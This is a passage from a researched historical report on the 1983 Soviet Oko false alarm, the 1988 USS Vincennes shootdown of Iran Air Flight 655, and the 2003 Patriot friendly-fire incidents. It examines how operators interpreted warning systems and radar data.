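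Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and a software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software. Votintsev had put such a department in every unit under his command, one of his successors recalls in *Zona otvetstvennosti* (Pozdeev, 2019), a Russian book about the general. Petrov also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the control center to stay familiar with the system. He was on duty that night because a colleague was ill, and he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks.

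Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a panel on the wall lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The system reported with "high reliability" that the United States had fired a missile. More reports followed, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), which draws on David Hoffman's history of the period. The computer eventually counted five missiles, and Petrov's staff began to panic.

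Petrov had few ways to check the report. He first looked at data from other Oko satellites, which matched the warning, according to Chatham House. This is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's position. The designers had several satellites watch the same missile fields partly so that the sun would not blind them all at once. But even if a second satellite reported launches, it could not independently confirm the warning, because it used the same kind of sensor and sent its data to the same software.

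The satellites also carried smaller telescopes, which probably gave operators a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. Poor weather prevented a visual check that night. Over-the-horizon radars were supposed to detect launches in America by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but Podvig writes that they never played a significant role in Soviet warning. Ordinary ground radars would have been the best check, but they would not have detected anything until the missiles were about halfway to their targets.

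The last clue was that the console showed a reliability level of "3", the highest. Petrov found this suspicious because the system should not have been technically able to reach that level under the conditions that night.

Petrov's superiors may already have had the warning, since Forden and colleagues infer from his later account that General Staff officers were calling him for more information. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He reported the warning as a false alarm and waited to find out whether he was right.

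### What Petrov knew and what he assumed

Accounts of the night list half a dozen reasons for his decision, some based on the data in front of him and others on beliefs he held before the siren sounded.

| Reason | Source | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The reliability level was too high for the conditions | Evidence about the computer | Strong, if he remembered the system's limits correctly |
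| The telescopes showed no missiles | Evidence | Weak, because poor weather prevented a proper check |
| The radars had detected nothing | Evidence, but only later | None for roughly the first 15 minutes |
| Oko was new, and its builders had rushed it into service | Prior belief, from experience | Moderate |
| A real attack would involve hundreds of missiles from several bases | Prior belief about American strategy, from training | Decisive for Petrov, but dependent on the training |
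| The United States would not attack so suddenly | Prior belief, or instinct | Weak |

Many of Oko's known failures had involved satellites that stopped working. A failed satellite makes the system miss a launch but gives little reason to expect a false alarm. Petrov's weeks of work on the computer were more relevant, because he had learned what kinds of mistakes the software could make. Bruce Blair, the nuclear command scholar, met Petrov several times and believed that Petrov's background had kept him from accepting a computer's assessment as final.

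Petrov gave most weight to the number of missiles. According to Forden, Petrov explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His instructors had repeatedly told him that an American attack would be massive. Five missiles from a single base could not have destroyed the Soviet forces, so an attacker would have invited retaliation and gained very little.

A small attack was conceivable, though the argument is sensible. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, began an intelligence operation to look for signs of a surprise first strike, and Soviet officials feared one aimed at their leadership. In January 1995 Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile. Someone applying Petrov's rule would have dismissed a single missile, but it was enough to involve President Boris Yeltsin, because one warhead exploding at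 high altitude could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

The rule also worked in 1983 only because the error was small. The number of false launches depended on how many clouds reflected sunlight. Forden writes that if the reflections had produced hundreds of reports, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. A large false attack, like the mass raid that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979, would have met Petrov's standard for a real one.

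Petrov thought the odds were even, but the consequences of being wrong favored calling the alarm false. If he had dismissed a real attack, the radars would have detected the missiles within minutes, although his superiors would have lost part of the extra time that Oko was meant to provide. If he had confirmed a false attack, his superiors would have begun preparing for war on the word of the man who knew the system best.

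### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

The summary of Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says Petrov's thinking "averted nuclear war". An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says he "likely" did so. Either claim is true only if the Soviet leadership was ready to launch on satellite evidence alone and Petrov's report stopped them.

Petrov could neither order a launch nor prevent one. His center reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which ranked below the Air Defense Forces, the General Staff and the political leadership. Sources disagree about whether he could have kept the alarm from reaching his superiors. Forden wrote that Petrov refused to pass it on. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who has studied the Soviet system for decades, told Korducki that any launch alert went up the chain automatically. If Podvig is right, Petrov's superiors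 received the computer's warning and Petrov's doubts at about the same time, and could weigh one against the other.

Radar would soon have given Soviet officers better evidence. By 1979 the Soviet Union had completed a network of warning radars at six sites, including one on the Kola Peninsula in the far north and one in Latvia that could detect missiles from American territory. These radars could independently confirm a satellite report, and Podvig notes that they also measured a missile's path more accurately than the satellites did. Because there were no missiles that night, the radars would have detected none, giving any officer who had believed the first report a strong reason to doubt it.

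Soviet procedure also put several steps between a warning and a launch. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. He explained that the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order later. The decision to fire would have come after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House similarly describes the Soviet posture as launch under attack rather than launch on warning.

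The design of the warning system supports him. Its main task was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and its builders did not require it to detect isolated launches. Five missiles could have caused terrible destruction but could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. The leadership could have waited for radar to confirm the attack, or even for the first explosions, and still had most of its weapons.

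Podvig has described the Soviet posture differently in the past. In its abstract, *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig 1994) called the satellites vital to a launch on warning capability that was important to deterrence in both countries. The article he wrote with Forden and Postol in 2000 describes the launch arrangements of 1983 as unclear. These statements do not contradict his present view, since a country can build a capability without planning to rely on it. But they show that outsiders have had to piece together the procedure gradually, and written rules cannot justify his certainty about what "nobody" would have done.

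A recent incident also gave reason to worry about how Soviet commanders would act under pressure. On 1 September, less than four weeks before the alarm, Soviet air defense shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Ground controllers mistook it for an American reconnaissance plane and ordered a fighter pilot to fire, even though he had reported flashing lights on the aircraft. A nuclear launch required far higher authority and more steps, but the case shows that a mistaken identification could pass through a Soviet chain of command and result in a lethal order.

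If Petrov had reported differently, the most plausible result is therefore a preliminary command, followed by some very dangerous minutes until the radars showed nothing. American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing. Reporters had asked the Pentagon about the reverse of this chain reaction in 1980. Petrov made this outcome less likely, in an organization that took pride in having computers judge the data. Podvig credits him with "courage and guts" for contradicting the computers.

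Petrov's superiors first praised him, then questioned him repeatedly, and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook, according to press reports collected by the National Security Archive. Petrov believed the investigators wanted to blame a person for the faults of the equipment. In 2004 he said that if the authorities had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the system's developers. Votintsev, whose troops operated Oko, became a Hero of Socialist Labor in February 1984, less than five months after the alarm.

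### Perimeter

If Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, they had to consider that the first ones might kill them. Perimeter, the bunker system often called "Dead Hand" in the West, was meant to make retaliation possible even if they were dead.

As far as outsiders know, Perimeter was semi-automatic. Machines checked whether the conditions for retaliation existed and transmitted the orders, but people had to start the process. It is unclear how much those people could decide. An officer free to refuse could do what Petrov did, but one with orders to launch whenever the conditions appeared on a panel would add little judgment of his own. The officers in the bunker would also have had much less information than Petrov, since by then they would have lost contact with the commanders who might have told them the readings were wrong.

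Some experts describe the Russian posture as more automatic than this. Postol (2022) argued that growing American firepower and the shortcomings of Russia's satellites had forced Russia into a "doomsday posture", in which its nuclear forces would launch automatically under certain conditions. His claim is about Russia in 2022 and does not establish that Perimeter worked without people in the 1980s.

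Perimeter's published conditions would have made an error like Oko's less dangerous, because sunlight that looked like a missile launch could not also imitate nuclear explosions on Soviet territory or cut the lines to Moscow. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after his death would also have had less reason to act on a satellite warning in the first few minutes. The danger would have come from a different kind of error, such as full retaliation for a nuclear accident or for a smaller attack that happened to destroy communications. The officers in the bunker would then have been the last people able to stop it.

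## Why did the USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner in 1988?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai, but the cruiser's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The ship's radar tracked the airliner correctly from takeoff to impact, and most of the false information came from the people who passed the data to the captain. In the earlier incidents at NORAD and in the Soviet Union, warning systems had produced false reports of attacks and people had rejected them.

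The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote within four weeks. Two of his superiors, General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments. They approved most of Fogarty's conclusions but disagreed about how much one of the crew's errors mattered. Times below are in Greenwich Mean Time, as in Fogarty's report, and distances are in nautical miles.

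### A crew expecting an attack

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and from 1984 both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, counts 248 such attacks by June 1987, 153 of them by Iraq. In 1987 the United States put eleven Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag and began to escort them. On 17 May that year, an Iraqi fighter attacked an American frigate, the USS Stark, by mistake.

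After the attack on the Stark, revised rules of engagement made clear that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. They still had to identify an aircraft positively before firing, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Standing orders for the Gulf described a suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that it would probably come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. An ordinary course therefore could not fully establish that an airliner was harmless. Another instruction required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

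The intelligence that summer also made an air attack seem likely. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield on the Strait of Hormuz, and F-14s flew from there every day until 2 July. Intelligence officers reported that Iran was adapting aircraft to attack ships and training pilots for suicide missions. They also warned of an unusual assault over the Fourth of July weekend. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the Navy's own historical account, says that analysts judged it possible for F-14s to carry anti-ship missiles, but nobody had intelligence of them doing so.

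American ships had little experience challenging airliners. Between 2 June and 2 July they issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the Gulf, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial flights. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single regional control center in one week of July.

On the morning of 3 July, 13 armed boats from Iran's Revolutionary Guard were challenging merchant ships near the strait. The Vincennes sent its helicopter to watch them, and at 06:15 the helicopter's crew reported gunfire from one of the boats. Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, toward the boats at high speed. Two of the boats turned toward the ships. Rogers asked for and received permission to fire, and opened fire at 06:43. Seven minutes later one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at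 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the darkened room where Rogers was directing the fight.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, at 06:47. The Vincennes was then 47 miles from the airfield and almost directly under the airliner's assigned airway.

### The seven minutes of Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar and the ship's missiles to computers that can track many objects at once. Aegis could measure an aircraft's position, speed and height but not determine its type, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised that it could. Operators could not even judge an aircraft's size from the radar echo.

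Rogers was occupied with the boats, so he relied on subordinates for the air picture. An identification supervisor queried aircraft by IFF. A tactical information coordinator kept the tracks current and announced changes over an internal voice circuit. Both worked under an anti-air warfare coordinator, whom Crist described as inexperienced. Rogers had moved his most trusted air defense officer from that post to the seat beside him to advise him directly.

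The ship's computers recorded the radar data on tape. Investigators compared the tapes with voice recordings and with what the crew remembered.

| Time | What Aegis recorded about Flight 655 | What happened in the command center |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labeled the track "unknown assumed enemy"; several people thought they heard a report of an F-14 or F-4 |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor looked at the airline schedule |
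| 06:49 | About 40 miles | The crew sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots; civilian IFF code only | The supervisor reported a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The ship told headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him |
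| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | From about 06:53:45, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hit |

The recorded radio warnings are strong evidence that correct data were available in the room. Operators read the aircraft's height aloud in several of them, and the figures rose from 4,000 feet at 06:49 to 7,000 at 06:51 and 10,000 at 06:52. Anyone who had written them down would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. The ship's computers also kept sending correct heights to other ships until the missiles hit.

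Aegis required people to authorize the shot, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and they struggled to do so. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar at least 22 times, but the requests failed because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed his part of the sequence. The coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons and selected the missile only after Rogers had turned the key.

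### How did an airliner appear to send a military code?

Only military aircraft use IFF Mode II, but civilian aircraft also use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not show whether an aircraft is military or civilian. Flight 655 transmitted Mode III code 6760 from takeoff until the missiles hit. The identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence had associated with Iranian F-14s. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment.

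Aegis queried every nearby air track about once a minute and attached each reply to the track it came from. Its records show no Mode II reply from Flight 655. But the supervisor could also query an aircraft himself with a separate device. After he selected a track, the device accepted replies only from a limited zone around it, called the range gate. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so he had to move it by hand.

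Fogarty concluded from the tapes that the supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved toward the ship during that time, but the range gate stayed on the airfield. If a military aircraft there answered the query, its Mode II code would have appeared on the device while the supervisor was watching the airliner. A signal from the ground could have reached the ship because a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves that morning and carrying them unusually far.

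Nobody identified the aircraft that replied. Cox considers an F-14 on the ground most likely, while Fogarty listed an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport as possibilities. One C-130 took off just as the ship launched its missiles. It was using Mode I code 11, which is easy to confuse with Mode II code 1100. This C-130 may have influenced what witnesses remembered, but it took off four minutes too late to explain the first report of an F-14.

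The crew had two chances to correct the mistake. The tactical information coordinator questioned the aircraft again and received only Mode III, which did little to reassure him because Iranian military aircraft were known to use both modes. Cox writes that the anti-air warfare coordinator also had a sailor look for the flight in the airline schedule, but the sailor failed to find it. Cox blames the dark room, the flight's delay and a difference in time zones. The time zones should not have hidden the flight completely, though, because the schedule gave its departure as 09:50 Iranian time and it took off at 09:47 on the clock Cox uses.

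Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of Rogers, which from then on showed this human mistake alongside the accurate radar data.

### Can the track number explain the reports of descent?

Crowe called the false height "by far the most puzzling mistake". The most popular technical explanation is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft.

American and allied ships shared their tracks over a data network. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides gave it 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131. At 06:51 a British destroyer, HMS Manchester, joined the network and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who still thought of the airliner as 4474 would now have received another aircraft's data.

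According to Cox, Rogers did this. He asked about track 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a Navy jet on its way to a carrier. Fogarty's timeline doesn't include this exchange, but the tapes partly support Cox's account. At 06:52, when track 4474 was flying at 448 knots, an operator called it up for five seconds. The ship later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, much closer to the Navy jet's speed than to the airliner's 380.

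Dotterway also supports this explanation. She interviewed Rogers and used regression and correlation to compare the tapes with the crew's recollections. She concluded that the crew had failed to distinguish between two aircraft and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. But the recollections are a weak basis for statistics, because the crew had talked to each other and seen the aircraft fall before they gave evidence. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the same school, treats the switched numbers as only one possible explanation.

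Fogarty found no case of two aircraft carrying the same track number at the same time, and concluded that no tracks had been mixed up on the network. This does not fully answer Rogers's argument, because a person can ask for an old number even if the computers have reassigned it correctly.

Timing is a more serious problem. The number 4474 disappeared from the Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, which was 06:53:39 at the latest. According to Fogarty, the heights reported to Rogers were still correct at about 06:53:45. The jet was also above 11,000 feet when the operator called it up, but several witnesses remembered a height of about 7,800 feet. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of the reports of descent, remembered that the airliner's number had changed while it was still more than 30 miles away. The old number could explain the false speed, and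 perhaps one wrong answer to Rogers, but it does not explain why the coordinator repeatedly reported a descent.

Fogarty suggested a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have read out only the distance, which really was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude. Or the coordinator may have confused the two numbers on his own screen. At the start of 06:54 the airliner was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" could have meant miles or thousands of feet.

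The figure of 7,800 feet was probably the airliner's altitude as it fell after the missile hit. Fogarty matched one witness's memory of the figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after impact. This fits the tapes, which recorded the aircraft at 8,300 feet 31 seconds after impact and at 6,500 feet ten seconds later. Some of the crew therefore seem to have remembered the airliner's fall as if it had happened before they fired.

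### Accurate data on poor displays

The engineers who examined the tapes said the data were as good as any they had worked with. Fogarty called the system's performance "excellent" and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The radar deserved this praise, but the system as a whole deserved less, because its displays made the errors hard to notice.

Rogers and his adviser followed the battle on four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its height. To find the height, an officer had to look down at a small text display on his own console. That display gave only the current height, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, he had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two while someone beside him shouted reports about the same aircraft. After visiting a mock-up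 of the system, Crowe recommended that the large screens show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This was one of several display changes that officials proposed after the shootdown.

Rogers did not usually read the text display himself, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. His adviser had one in front of him but did not check it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these operators before and considered them reliable. Crist criticized him severely, because a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser's mistake was nearly the opposite of automation bias, in the sense of trusting a machine too much.

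### "Scenario fulfillment"

Because the crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived after the hearings had ended. Their explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously reject or misread evidence that does not fit what they have become convinced is happening.

Fogarty applied the idea mainly to the tactical information coordinator. After hearing about the Mode II reply, the coordinator was certain that the aircraft was an F-14. It was flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings, and he expected an attacking aircraft to dive next. Fogarty concluded that the coordinator had then distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

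The way the room was organized let his error spread. The coordinator considered the anti-air warfare coordinator weak, so he took over as the leading voice in the air defense team. He feared that the gunboats would make the senior officers forget the aircraft, so he used every pause on the voice circuit to report on it. By the end he was shouting. Three others agreed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached this conclusion independently. They had all heard the same circuit, so their agreement was poor confirmation.

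Scenario fulfillment explains why the crew's errors about the aircraft's type, speed and height all made it seem more threatening. Someone who simply misreads numbers should sometimes make an aircraft seem less threatening. But the explanation fits almost any mistake by someone already convinced that an aircraft is hostile. The doctors offered it after the fact, and the evidence is also consistent with a tired man in a noisy room confusing distance with height.

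### Did the false height decide the matter?

Crowe thought it probably had not. Even at 13,000 feet and nine miles, he argued, the aircraft was low enough to attack the ship, and Rogers had no time to resolve his other doubts. Crowe also discounted the importance of the F-14 report, arguing that without it the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

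Crowe believed the real causes were outside Rogers's control. The ship was already fighting gunboats when an aircraft took off from a military airfield and flew straight at it. The aircraft did not answer warnings and emitted no radar signals that would have identified it. Crowe argued that Rogers had every right to suspect it was connected with the gunboats "until proved otherwise," and that no such proof came.

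Crist disagreed about the height, writing that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and that the reports had a direct bearing on the decision to fire. Fogarty also considered height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

Rogers's behavior supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles, and his adviser urged him to, but he waited because his crew had detected no fighter radar. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing steadily might have persuaded him to wait again. However, he had only seconds left to act on such a report. His missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and an aircraft with Maverick missiles could have hit the ship from 13 miles.

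If Crowe was right, a crew that read the airliner's altitude correctly and received no false IFF reply would probably still have shot it down. Under the rules as he described them, the pilots could have saved themselves only by answering a radio call or turning away.

### What the crew of the USS Sides saw

The USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had a less advanced radar. Its captain, David Carlson, had heard the Vincennes describe the aircraft as an F-14. According to Cox, Carlson pointed his ship's missile radar at the aircraft because a fighter's crew would probably detect the beam and react. The aircraft did not react, gave off no fighter signals and continued to climb, so Carlson concluded that it was an airliner.

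Fogarty recorded a narrower judgment by Carlson, who decided the aircraft was no threat partly because its course would take it past his own ship, and then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. That reason would not have ruled out a threat to the Vincennes. But two of Carlson's men recognized the aircraft as a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular service. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the Sides's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another man on the Sides described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

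People on the USS Sides had heard the same F-14 label and still saw the aircraft climb, which weakens the idea that the label alone caused the Vincennes crew to misread the aircraft's altitude. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying toward it.

Carlson's assessment was correct, but he did not pass it on to the captain of the Vincennes because he assumed that the cruiser, with its Aegis system, had a better picture than he did.

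Officials told Reuters that the Montgomery had also seen the airliner level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. Fogarty found that the Montgomery never had the aircraft on radar, so only the Sides can count as a second source on its altitude.

### Where the Vincennes was, and why

Crowe treated the shortage of time as outside Rogers's control, but critics in the Navy thought Rogers had helped to create it. According to Cox, the Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because of its technology and partly because of Rogers's aggressive handling. That morning Rogers had moved the ship 50 miles from its station toward the strait before a superior ordered him back. He turned toward the strait again when the helicopter reported gunfire.

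The pursuit took the ship into Iranian territorial waters. Fogarty's findings included this, but the military removed it from the version it first released. Crowe told reporters that the ship had been in international waters and later admitted this was wrong. The crew had also claimed to be in international waters in their warnings to the airliner.

The rules allowed a ship to follow attackers into territorial waters if they continued to pose an imminent threat. Fogarty thought Rogers had applied them correctly, since the boats had fired on his helicopter and were approaching his ships. Cox, however, writes that the boats had fired a short burst, probably as a warning, and were not attacking merchant ships at the time. He also says that Rogers broke standing orders when he entered Iranian waters, and that the admiral who gave him permission to fire did not know where Rogers was.

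The dispute matters because a ship farther from the coast would have had more time to watch an aircraft from Bandar Abbas. Crowe acknowledged that operating so close to an airfield greatly reduced the advantage of a long-range radar. The decision to chase the boats left the crew little time to discover that they had misread the aircraft's height, though it does not explain why they misread it.

The crew's errors also shaped the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its corridor, and emitting electronic signals that indicated an F-14. The speed he gave matches the ship's report of 445 knots, or about 512 miles per hour. Fogarty contradicted all of Crowe's claims, but he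 recommended no punishment, and his superiors agreed. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

### What the international investigation found

Iran brought the case to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ICAO's Council met on 13 and 14 July and ordered a fact-finding investigation, which it considered in December. Iran later stressed in its *Memorial* to the International Court of Justice that Flight 655 was a scheduled flight inside an international civil corridor, two points that Fogarty had already accepted.

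The investigators confirmed that the Navy had sent warnings, but the airliner could not have received many of them. According to UPI (1988), the airliner had no equipment for the military distress frequency, on which the Vincennes sent seven challenges. The Navy should have expected this, since it briefed crews arriving in the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency.

The remaining warnings went out on the civilian emergency frequency, which a notice to pilots had required aircraft in the Gulf to monitor. Crowe called the failure to do so "significantly negligent". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centers. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known the warnings were for him. The ICAO investigators found that only one was specific to Flight 655, according to the Los Angeles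 Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the last, which came from the Sides and included a transponder code.

The airliner's silence was therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, much like a missing IFF reply, but Rogers listed it among his reasons for firing. The crew of the Vincennes also could not listen to the pilot's conversations with air traffic controllers, which might have revealed what kind of aircraft it was. The ship's only suitable radio was set to the emergency frequency, and changing the preset channels could take an hour.

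ICAO's investigators also found that the aircraft had flown like a commercial flight. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) describes the airliner's crew as properly qualified, with no sign they were unfit to fly. Iran's representative was dissatisfied with the ICAO Council's response and warned that its decision was "only paving the way for future occurrences of such acts of violence".

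## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that its computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April, a battery in Iraq fired at what its screens showed as a ballistic missile and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The Patriot crews believed false information from their own system, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misreported accurate radar data.

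### Missile defense in crowded airspace

The Army sent Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary. A crew following these orders had no reason to fire at any aircraft, Iraqi or friendly, unless the system displayed it as a missile.

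When the computer classified a track as a missile, it in effect also identified the track as hostile. A crew that sees an aircraft has to ask whose it is, but hardly anyone would ask that about a missile flying toward the battery.

Crews had good reason to fear missing a real missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Dallas television reporter who traveled with a Patriot battalion, describes intelligence briefings that predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads. On 20 March a Patriot battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait, where 4,000 soldiers and a hundred helicopters were waiting at one assembly area. According to FlightGlobal, the battery that hit the Tornado had shot down a ballistic missile the day before.

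### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March GMT), it had just begun its descent from 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no answer, and fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

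McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, writes that the Tornado was making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives toward the runway. An anti-radiation missile also descends quickly as it nears its target, so the landing could resemble a missile attack to a radar near the flight path. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were broad enough that it classified the Tornado as one.

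The Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than concentrating on the missiles Iraq had or on how to recognize a false alarm.

It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The Board of Inquiry estimated that they had about one minute, and FlightGlobal adds that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. He may have counted only the last part of the decision, but he does not explain the figure. The Board's estimate deserves more weight because it had witness statements and worked alongside American investigators. If the crew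 had a minute, they could have watched the track a little longer, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the computer's classification.

The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile themselves. It does not say whether Patriot was in automatic mode. If it was, the crew's real choice would have been whether to stop the launch.

### Why nothing showed that the Tornado was friendly

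The battery was querying aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, and its equipment worked throughout, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground engineers had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the flight and found no fault. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the Board of Inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission.

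The Board thought the transponder had most likely lost power. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew could check that the switches were set correctly and still not know that the transponder had failed. Pilots had procedures for returning without IFF, but they could use them only if they knew about the failure.

The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Board concluded that this made the accident more likely. Mode 1 would have helped if the failure had affected only the encrypted part of the Tornado's equipment. But the aircraft could not have answered in either mode if the whole transponder had lost power. This would have been a common-mode failure, since both modes depended on one power supply.

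The codes were probably missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. Investigators called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the wider network, not that its machines ran without people. A data link would have given the crew information from other radars and controllers about nearby aircraft. The Board thought this would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

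McCarthy considers the radio relay too slow for the crew to ask about a track during an apparent attack. But headquarters could have used it earlier to send the crew narrower missile criteria to enter by hand. The planners who wrote the approach procedures for Ali Al Salem could also have routed returning aircraft away from the Patriots, but they did not consider where the batteries were or how far their missiles could reach.

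American and British officials summarized these findings differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British Board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules. But five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned Patriot and how the Army used it, so blaming only the transponder leaves out most of what the Board found.

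### How could everyone follow the rules?

In a thesis written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, McCarthy tries to explain how so many reasonable decisions ended in a shootdown. Leveson's method treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organization is supposed to set limits on the level below it and receive reports on whether those limits hold. People at every level act on a "process model", their belief about the state of whatever they control. An accident can happen when that belief is wrong, even if everyone acts sensibly on it.

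McCarthy applied this method to each level, from the two crews to the headquarters in Qatar.

| Level | What it did | What it missed or wrongly assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Fired in self-defense, as the rules allowed | Assumed that Mode 4 would identify friendly aircraft |
| Tornado crew | Checked the IFF switches and flew the published approach | Believed the transponder was working |
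| British air wing | Tested Mode 4 before takeoff | Did not test the other modes; assumed pilots would learn of any later fault |
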